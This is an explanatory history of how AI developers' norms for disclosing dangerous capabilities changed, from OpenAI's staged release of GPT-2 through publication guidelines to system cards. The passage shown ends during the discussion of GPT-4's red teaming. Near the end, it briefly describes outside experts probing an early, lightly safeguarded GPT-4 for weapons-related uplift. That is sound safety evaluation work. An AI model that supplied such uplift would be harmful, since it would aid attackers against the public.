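# How norms for disclosing dangerous AI capabilities changed from GPT-2 to system cards

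## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the backlash, 2019

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes build systems that could help someone do harm. They decide what to publish, when, and to whom based partly on law and business and partly on publication norms, a field's shared expectations about these choices. In 2019 AI researchers expected one another to publish nearly everything. By 2026 the leading companies routinely issued system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards but leave out hazardous detail. The public argument that led to this change began with GPT-2, a text generator.

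"Disclosure" covers four separate acts, and people arguing about GPT-2 often talked past one another because they conflated them. A developer can release the model, publish the method, announce that the model has a certain capability, or publish details of the tests behind that finding. Releasing the model in practice means releasing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone run and alter it. The method is the design, code and data from which others could build something similar. Announcing a finding doesn't give others the capability itself, as releasing weights does, or anything else they can use, but it may still create an information hazard, which is a risk from spreading true information. The attention hazard is especially relevant here. It arises when publicity draws people to a harmful possibility they would otherwise have ignored.

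AI researchers had long shared their work openly. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes the usual process. A team trains a model with some change to the usual technique, writes up the result for a conference, and uploads the code and the trained model to a site such as GitHub. Others can check the claim and build on it, and the team members gain the publications their careers depend on.

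Some people in the field had questioned open publication before GPT-2. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) quoted Brent Hecht, a professor at Northwestern University, who called openness a core principle of computer science but said that recent events had made him question it. Hecht still wanted potentially harmful research published, along with a discussion of remedies. Jack Clark of OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that began as a non-profit, thought that in rare cases researchers should not publish at all. OpenAI also warned in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI lab was making that argument in public.

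### What OpenAI published and withheld in February

GPT-2 is a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could continue a prompt for a page or more in mostly coherent prose.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. With the post, it released a technical paper, samples of the model's writing, code for generating text, and the weights of the smallest of four versions. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. This made the finding fully public, but disclosed the method only in outline and the model only in a weak form. OpenAI had few test details to give. The post reported benchmark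 scores for reading and prediction, but included little about misuse beyond the remark that OpenAI could retrain the model to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology": misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

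A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane interviewed for the thesis under the pseudonym Cameron, recalled colleagues trying the model during 2018 and advising against release before the American midterm elections. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that they had to speak first if they wanted to frame the subject. Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing". He thought labs had to start changing their norms while the idea still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready when it became serious.

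The claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous" to release came from headlines, not from OpenAI's post. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts that OpenAI had sent selected journalists an embargoed email, half about this model and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and that many stories appeared the same day. Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". A day later, the Independent ran a story by Cockburn (2019) under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which attributed a journalist's interpretation to OpenAI. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's own position was that it did not know this model to be dangerous and was not completely sure that it wasn't. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, later called the headline "overwrought", but the claim persisted. When the full model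 came out in November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) stated as fact that its creators had initially deemed it too dangerous, and the comparison came back in 2026. Withholding a model over misuse does invite the inference that it is dangerous, but the headlines presented OpenAI's uncertainty as a definite judgment, and a good part of the backlash was directed at that judgment.

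### Nine months and four models

In February it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever release the larger versions. In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing versions of a model in order of size, with time between them to study the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's account of the episode, sets out the sequence of releases. The sizes below are corrected; OpenAI first reported the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

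| 2019 | Model released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models, first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

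For the May release, OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would replicate the model, signs of use in the wild, proofs of concept, demand for beneficial uses, and outside advice. It judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest model but a much lower risk than the largest, and thought many groups could already train an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had also become more cautious about language models in general because readers were finding their output convincing. OpenAI justified the November release by citing minimal evidence of misuse, a growing list of useful applications, and the fact that withholding the model no longer prevented much.

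Between release stages, OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger models: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, the University of Oregon, and the University of Texas at Austin. Each partner could use the model only for purposes named in its agreement, could not share it, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. Partners also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreements therefore covered findings and test details as well as model weights. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that each agreement took extensive negotiation and that the approach would be hard to scale.

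### What the studies found

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believe the model's writing. They gave it the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions, and picked the three or four most readable from each set. Survey respondents found the 355-million model's texts credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to genuine Times articles. (An article by the same researchers in Foreign Affairs put the gap wider, at 72% in one cohort against 83% for the real newspaper.)

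Hand-picking shows a model at its best, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up in which a script, not a person, screened out outputs with obvious faults. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised credibility less than the previous increase in size had, and mainly improved the best outputs rather than the average. Respondents also explained away errors they had noticed if the story seemed plausible. By this measure, most of the gain in deceptiveness was already public by August, so withholding the last model until November did little to protect readers. However, the surveys measured only whether people found the text credible, and did not test whether it changed their minds or led them to act.

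OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy in a test on 5,000 web documents and 5,000 generated ones, each roughly a page long. Accuracy was lower on shorter passages and depended heavily on how the model's words were sampled. A detector trained on text from one sampling method could do no better than chance on text from another. If one post in a hundred on a site is machine-written, a detector that errs 5% of the time on both human and machine text will flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it catches. OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or better.

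The Middlebury researchers asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected writings from four ideologies (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist), retrained a copy of the model on each, and generated about 50 texts per copy. Keyword counts and topic clustering showed that the outputs mostly kept to the ideology of their sources. An existing detector did much worse on these texts than on ordinary GPT-2 output, though the sample was small. The test established that a person with modest skill could produce propaganda matching a chosen ideology, but not whether anyone would do so or whether the propaganda would work. OpenAI printed the report as an appendix with its source texts, training settings and prompt, so evidently nobody involved in 2019 thought that the details of a misuse test needed withholding.

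OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns to see whether anyone was trying to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, a few of them with explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. OpenAI believed the discussion "was due to media attention following GPT-2's initial release", and it had declined by mid-May.

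This is the earliest evidence in this history on whether disclosure attracts misusers, and it is limited. Interest rose and fell with the press coverage, which is consistent with publicity having caused it. But OpenAI gave no counts, named no forums and reported no baseline from before the announcement, so the attribution to publicity is a judgement, not a measurement. The effect of announcing the capability also cannot be separated from the effect of withholding the model, because the press covered both together. The observation supports the weaker fear, that publicity makes unskilled people talk about misuse. It neither supports nor refutes the stronger fear, that publicity attracts people who can carry it out. OpenAI acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments do not plan on public forums, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

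### The charges against OpenAI

Much of the research community was scornful, and the most common accusation was hype. Within a day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized the academic objections that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only have withheld it to generate press. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet reproduced in The Lowdown's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, was more measured in his post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), carried by Zeus News. He found it equally plausible that the staff were genuinely worried and that they had orchestrated the coverage, as he thought they had done before with immature work. The reaction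 was made worse because journalists had tried the full model before outside academics could.

OpenAI's defenders answered that the staged release was meant to attract attention. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman (2019) argued that the field should practice such decisions on a low-stakes case, and that legislators would not act without some publicity. Shevlane adds a structural explanation that seems right. When a lab says its model poses new risks, it also implies that the model is new, and researchers preoccupied with credit will take that as a boast. The interviews suggest sincere concern mixed with deliberate symbolism, though they rely on later recollections from people with a stake in the story.

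The complaint about reproducibility was more substantial. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, pointed out that researchers check extraordinary claims by running the code. He argued that OpenAI could ask for trust because of its past open work, but less honest groups would ask for it too, and other labs might copy the secrecy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly feared that private labs, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, would now have a respectable one, and urged OpenAI to give academics the full model. It also thought OpenAI had misapplied "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security. Anandkumar objected that academics could not afford to train such models themselves. OpenAI's reply was the partnerships, which were much like Zelikman's proposal to give non-profit institutions access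 under contract. They were a partial answer at best, because there were only four partners and OpenAI could veto what they published.

In February, the critics had the stronger argument about the evidence of danger. EFF noted that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a risk assessment. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019), Yochai Benkler of Harvard doubted that cheaply produced text would affect most disinformation, since the most damaging kind works by appealing to existing hatreds. Zhang observed that the showcase sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, had a prompt so odd that nonsense could pass for creativity, and that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly. He also argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons,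 but that deceptive ones lose their force once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop.

Zelikman replied that text differs from pictures because people use it to tell one another most things, and that the likely abuse was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Fake comments on American net neutrality rules had been detectable because their wording was almost identical. GPT-2 could easily vary the wording, and a two-line comment does not require a page of coherent text. According to a correction in Zhang's essay, he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones. The Cornell surveys later gave some support to Zelikman's view of what the model could do, but the monitoring found nothing that contradicted Zhang's view of how people used it.

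### The people who built it anyway

Lipton's strongest point was that withholding ordinary work achieves nothing, and that any of dozens of strong labs could produce the same step within a month or two. A reader objected that OpenAI had conceded this and only wanted to gain time. Lipton was not persuaded, but the objection could at least be tested by checking how much time OpenAI gained.

In late May, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, the first model close to GPT-2 in design. They trained it on news articles so that a user could specify a headline and get a matching fake story. Human raters trusted its propaganda more than human-written propaganda. Zellers thought withholding a strong generator was more dangerous than releasing it, because defenders need one to study. Grover's largest version could detect text generated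 by itself and the smaller versions with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues replied that a release also enables misuse and that such defences are not impenetrable. The Grover team compromised by publishing the training code, the smaller generators and all the detectors, while sending the largest generator to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up the sender's name on Google. They made the largest generator public in September.

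In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google, and estimated that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". He told Shevlane that the secrecy had been part of the appeal, saying "if you make something off limits, you make it more enticing". Leahy intended no harm, but his is the one documented case from 2019 of publicity attracting someone capable, and he attributed much of the attraction to OpenAI's withholding of the model.

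Leahy then changed his mind about releasing his model. A call with Jack Clark about Russian disinformation shifted his view of the harms, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would do little damage but argued that the norm mattered more. If a lab asks for time because it is unsure how dangerous a system is, others should give it that time, since one day the system may be far more powerful. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm. His model had turned out much weaker than the original, but he wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that releasing it would still undermine his message.

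Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, disagreed. In August they put a 1.5-billion-parameter replica online, partly to show that people like them could make one. It scored between OpenAI's two largest models on standard measures. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no answer. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer, along with an ethical justification for the release.

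Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it took roughly four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something comparable. That is longer than Lipton predicted, and some of the delay came from restraint by people who disagreed with OpenAI's assessment. But OpenAI had already published the finding and most of the method. The main remaining obstacle was the computing bill, which Shevlane puts at $25,000 to $50,000 and which Google was willing to waive for several of the replicators. In November, Solaiman and colleagues gave up "security through obscurity" as a strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the model whatever OpenAI did. According to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), training a model of that class from scratch cost about $20 by 2024.

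## The search for shared publication rules, 2019–2021

OpenAI had set GPT-2's release schedule on its own, but within weeks it was asking others how such decisions should be made. In early March 2019 it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The guests played the review board of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, such as a system that finds software flaws, along with its code, training data and trained model. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report a small, unscientific poll of 20 AI researchers afterwards. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some wanted a review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict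 publication, labs should follow common standards rather than each invent their own.

A few companies had already begun to copy OpenAI. Crootof noted in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that Hugging Face had both limited the release of a social chatbot and described how people could misuse it. AI21 Labs had released only a mid-sized version of its text generator because models of that size were already public.

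### Computer security or biology?

Most people looked to computer security for a model. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In that practice, now usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later, when the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, to argue for publishing everything. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended releasing CTRL by saying that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them, as they do in information security. Aaron Gokaslan, who co-created the Brown replica of GPT-2, noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

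In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) collected these examples and warned that lessons from software might not hold for AI. One difficulty is knowing whom to notify. Software usually has an owner, such as Microsoft or Apple, who can fix a flaw. The Partnership on AI raised this question on its project page about realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human vision.

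Biologists who study dangerous pathogens are more cautious about publishing, but they had not settled what to publish either. In 2012 the journal Nature considered redacting a paper on how avian flu could spread between mammals. In 2018 another journal published an account of synthesizing horsepox, although microbiologists feared it could help someone bring back smallpox.

### What publication gives attackers and defenders

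Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or reduces misuse on balance. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so their answer is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe first considered what attackers could learn without publication. Publication makes less difference if attackers would have worked out the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. Researchers often also argue that another lab will soon publish the same thing, as Lipton did about GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe thought a lab should ignore this argument and ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every lab could cite the others as its reason to publish.

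Attackers also have to find the published work, understand it and be able to use it, which may take money, equipment or further expertise. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what a lab releases. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly discovered it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the computing needed for training.

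It also matters whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A warning is valuable if it reveals a hidden danger, but redundant if the only way to misuse the technology is obvious. The benefit also depends on how many people start working on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone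 build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to locks than to software, because AI systems can imitate people and often exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Automatic detection may not help much, since it might require monitoring private calls and raise false alarms about genuine ones. The Grover team had also found that when they used their own detector to filter the model's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would.

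### Working GPT-2 through the factors

The effect of withholding GPT-2 depended largely on the attacker. It hardly affected governments, which could train such a model themselves. A skilled person with enough computing power could rebuild it from the published method, as the two Brown students did by August. The unskilled people whom OpenAI saw discussing misuse on forums could not train or rebuild the model, so they would have needed the weights and probably an easy tool as well. The staged release therefore mostly held back people who could run a large model but not train one, and only for some months.

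Defenders had less to gain than the comparison with computer security implied. The potential misuse was obvious, so they hardly needed to see the model to recognise it. OpenAI's detector was not accurate enough for a website to rely on it alone, and no software update could make readers more sceptical. Large platforms such as Facebook employed researchers who could probably make similar discoveries themselves. Academics without much computing power most needed the weights, but OpenAI gave the larger models to only four institutions.

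By these factors, the full weights probably helped attackers more than defenders, which supports OpenAI's caution. But the framework also scales the result by how much harm is possible, and OpenAI's monitoring found no direct misuse, so the balance could favour attackers and still matter very little. Shevlane and Dafoe offered no way to measure any of the factors, so someone who thought GPT-2 harmless could use the same framework to justify releasing it. They also gave publicity only a small role, as one influence on whether attackers notice the research. The framework therefore allows for an attention hazard but doesn't help estimate its size.

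### Why the two sides talked past each other

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suspected that most people in the argument valued both openness and caution but disagreed about facts and forecasts. People weighed the risks differently, since publishing may help malicious people but restricting publication may concentrate power in a few rich labs. They also disagreed about whether withholding research achieves anything if another group will release it anyway, and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. If such systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise now, even on a harmless model.

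This describes the GPT-2 dispute well. Anandkumar objected to concentrated power, complaining that academics could not afford to train their own models. Lipton doubted that withholding the model would work. Zelikman, and eventually Leahy, cared most about the precedent for later systems. Even if Lipton was right about how little time OpenAI would gain, that would not affect Leahy's reason for keeping his replica private.

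Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that researchers can choose what to release, when, and to whom, and that the default in AI was often not the most open option. Researchers often withheld models, code or data, in many cases for practical or commercial reasons. Crootof warned that a company could therefore exaggerate a risk to protect its own interests, which she called the "pretext problem". Her answer was that a developer that withholds a model should still publish what it does and why it is being withheld, so that outsiders can judge whether the reason is credible.

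### What researchers thought

A survey taken while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model suggests that researchers were less attached to full openness than the backlash implied. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

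Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The question described this as a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethics of publishing, so agreeing did not commit anyone to withholding anything. Respondents also said how openly researchers should share three aspects of their work, drawn at random from seven. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The minimum most respondents required was therefore close to what OpenAI had published in February, although on average they thought researchers should be encouraged to share models.

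Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their work was somewhat less cited. Support for review was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority. The 59% is a reasonable sign that the idea was respectable by late 2019, but we cannot infer from it what people would accept once a review delayed their own papers.

### NeurIPS asks every author

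For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, "including possible societal consequences – both positive and negative". Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper for an inadequate statement alone. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

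*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications. Authors used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

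Authors had little reason to put effort into their broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports that more than 75% of surveyed submitters believed reviewers ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. The organisers wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. On the new checklist, authors indicated whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, which they could do anywhere in the paper. That discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight to nine pages. They also told reviewers to reward candour.

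Authors also reported on the checklist whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. A "yes" was generally preferable, but a "no" was not grounds for rejection. Authors worried about misuse therefore had to discuss it on the same form that encouraged them to publish their methods in full.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

The Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, dated 6 May 2021, was the most complete attempt at shared rules. It drew on research into biosecurity and cybersecurity and on two years of meetings, including an event with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and a day-long workshop at NeurIPS 2020. Rosie Campbell led the work, Ovadya and Abuhamad contributed to it, and Shevlane, Prunkl, Ashurst and OpenAI's Miles Brundage gave comments. These names recur throughout the debate, so the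 white paper's agreement with earlier work is weak evidence that the wider field agreed.

It addressed three audiences, with two recommendations for each.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more information in papers. 2. Make discussion of a project's consequences normal. |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier in a project. 4. Commend people who identify harms. |
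| Conferences and journals | 5. Make engagement with consequences part of peer review. 6. Set up a separate process to judge risky papers. |

Under the first recommendation, researchers would state what their work contributes and why they did it, discuss its likely consequences, and report how much computing power it used. The computing figure helps others reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis partly depends on knowing what a malicious group would need to train a similar model, and the figure shows this, but it also gives the group the same information.

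The Partnership on AI recommended that a paper discuss consequences in proportion to its contribution. For a small advance, a short statement citing earlier work might be enough, while a breakthrough should discuss in detail what the new capability adds. This was a sensible way to avoid boilerplate, since every facial recognition paper could otherwise repeat the same warning about surveillance. But it would not have settled the argument over GPT-2, because people disagreed about how large the advance was. The Partnership recognised that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate review process.

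The second recommendation included seminars, conversations with people in other disciplines, and exercises such as writing fiction about how people might use a technology. Leaders would ask about consequences while a project was still an idea, since changing a plan is easier than suppressing a result. They would also praise people who pointed out harms, because those people might otherwise fear losing funding or a publication.

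The advice to conferences was to separate two judgments. Ordinary reviewers would assess how well authors had thought about consequences, just as they assess knowledge of the earlier literature. Specialists from several fields would decide what to do about a paper that was good but dangerous. They might redact part of it, release it in stages or restrict the code to vetted people. The specialists should not rely only on the risks listed in the paper, because that would encourage authors to list fewer.

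These restrictions were for rare cases. The Partnership on AI thought researchers should publish most work as widely as possible, and mainly advised them to disclose more about their methods and the possible harms of their work. It asked them to think about what their systems might do, but set no standard for testing whether a model could help someone cause serious harm.

The white paper acknowledged what could go wrong. The extra work might not be worth the time it took from authors and overstretched reviewers. Badly designed rules could become box-ticking and cause resentment, or make people believe they had found every risk. Researchers might play down their contributions to avoid a greater duty to reflect on their work, or forgo valuable basic research that had no obvious social benefit. People from different cultures might also disagree about what counts as harm.

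The white paper also acknowledged that a published discussion of misuse could itself be an information hazard, giving malicious people a "roadmap". It suggested that authors could write the discussion for reviewers and redact parts before publication. That would make authors think about the details while keeping them from the public, though it depends on reviewers keeping them confidential. The Partnership on AI had asked on its project page whether people who want to cause harm lack ideas or resources, but the white paper offered no evidence on this. If they mostly lack resources, describing a possible misuse adds little risk, and releasing a working model adds much more.

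### Who took the advice

Meta is the clearest adopter of the Partnership on AI's guidelines. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that it was following them when it released its notes on developing a 175-billion-parameter language model, including a daily training log and the amount of computing used. It made smaller versions public and offered the largest to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Susan Zhang, one of the model's lead researchers, said in the Partnership's *Recommendations in Practice* that the team had been "fortunate to have PAI's thoughtful recommendations". But Meta was a member of the Partnership and already wanted to be open. It used the guidelines to publish more about its method, and this was a much easier test of them than persuading a lab to withhold something.

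The conference rules are weaker evidence of influence because NeurIPS introduced its ethics review and checklist before the white paper appeared. The checklist did spread to language research, where a major reviewing system based its form largely on it and two other sources, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*.

The 2021 NeurIPS ethics review shows how hard the sixth recommendation would be to carry out. Bengio, Raji and colleagues recruited 105 ethics reviewers and, in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, described the aim as "educational, not prohibitive". Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers rejected one on ethical grounds and accepted eight conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared. In a separate experiment, two committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other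 22, with only three in common, so whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

A more consistent process would still have covered only research submitted to conferences. The Partnership on AI noted that the line between publishing research and deploying a product is often unclear in AI, and listed common rules for deployment among the challenges that remained. It compared AI unfavourably with aviation, which has established safety standards and ways of holding companies accountable, and encouraged AI companies to develop similar protocols together. By then OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 over the internet, and no conference reviewed the terms.

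## How system cards became routine, 2020–2025

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, at first as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back through an application programming interface (API). People had argued about when OpenAI should release GPT-2's weights, but OpenAI never gave customers GPT-3's weights and did not promise to release them later.

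OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of releasing its weights. The sales would pay for research. The largest models were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights anyway. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, which would be impossible once people had downloaded the weights. Its staff reviewed each product built on the model before launch, asking who would use it and how its developers would deal with misuse. They were most wary of tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

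Keeping the weights also gave OpenAI better evidence of misuse. In 2019 it had watched forums for signs that people were abusing GPT-2, but now it could observe its own customers. According to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which covers the first two years, the misuse was often not the kind the company had feared most.

Outsiders were worse off than before because they could test GPT-3's answers only with OpenAI's permission and could not examine or alter the model itself. Tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, which started with very few researchers. People without access relied on the company's description of the model. The debate therefore shifted from whether a developer should release a model to what it should tell the public about a model it was selling.

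### From model cards to system cards

A format for such descriptions already existed. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a one- or two-page record. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, but they were addressing a different problem. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people, and buyers had no way of knowing this in advance. A model card would list a model's intended uses and the uses to avoid, and would break down its accuracy by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. The two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

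Mitchell and her co-authors worried mainly about well-meaning people using a model where it fails, and much less about deliberate misuse of a working model. They did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that a description of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". OpenAI wrote a model card for GPT-3, and the format spread widely. But a 2024 analysis of a large number of model cards by Liang and colleagues, cited in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

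Meta began using the term "system card" in February 2022 for an explanation of a whole AI system. That April, OpenAI published a document called "Risks and Limitations" with DALL·E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions. A link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the document's filename was "system-card". The change from "model card" to "system card" reflected the move to selling access to models, since a system includes both the model and the rules, filters and monitoring around it.

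Before the release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that they recommended limiting access to trusted users, and that OpenAI at first admitted only about 400 people. In the risk document, OpenAI also warned that demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar work, which is an attention hazard involving rival developers rather than criminals.

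Casper, Christoffersen and Yew pointed out in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that several imitations of DALL·E 2 appeared after OpenAI's publication. One of them, Stable Diffusion, could be downloaded by anyone and made it easy to produce sexual images of real people for blackmail or harassment. The order of events fits OpenAI's warning that rivals would follow. But Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues had wanted to release DALL·E 2 because others were already catching up, so the announcement may only have sped up work already under way.

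### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which was about 30 pages long, with the model in March 2023. After it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They had access to an early version with few safeguards, which showed what the model could do when it did not refuse.

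Testers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training, because it could find and explain public information that is hard to locate. But its answers were often too vague or impractical to use, and the longer ones contained more errors. Testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The exercise resembled an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. But OpenAI did not report the number of testers or questions, so readers could not tell whether saving several hours was typical.

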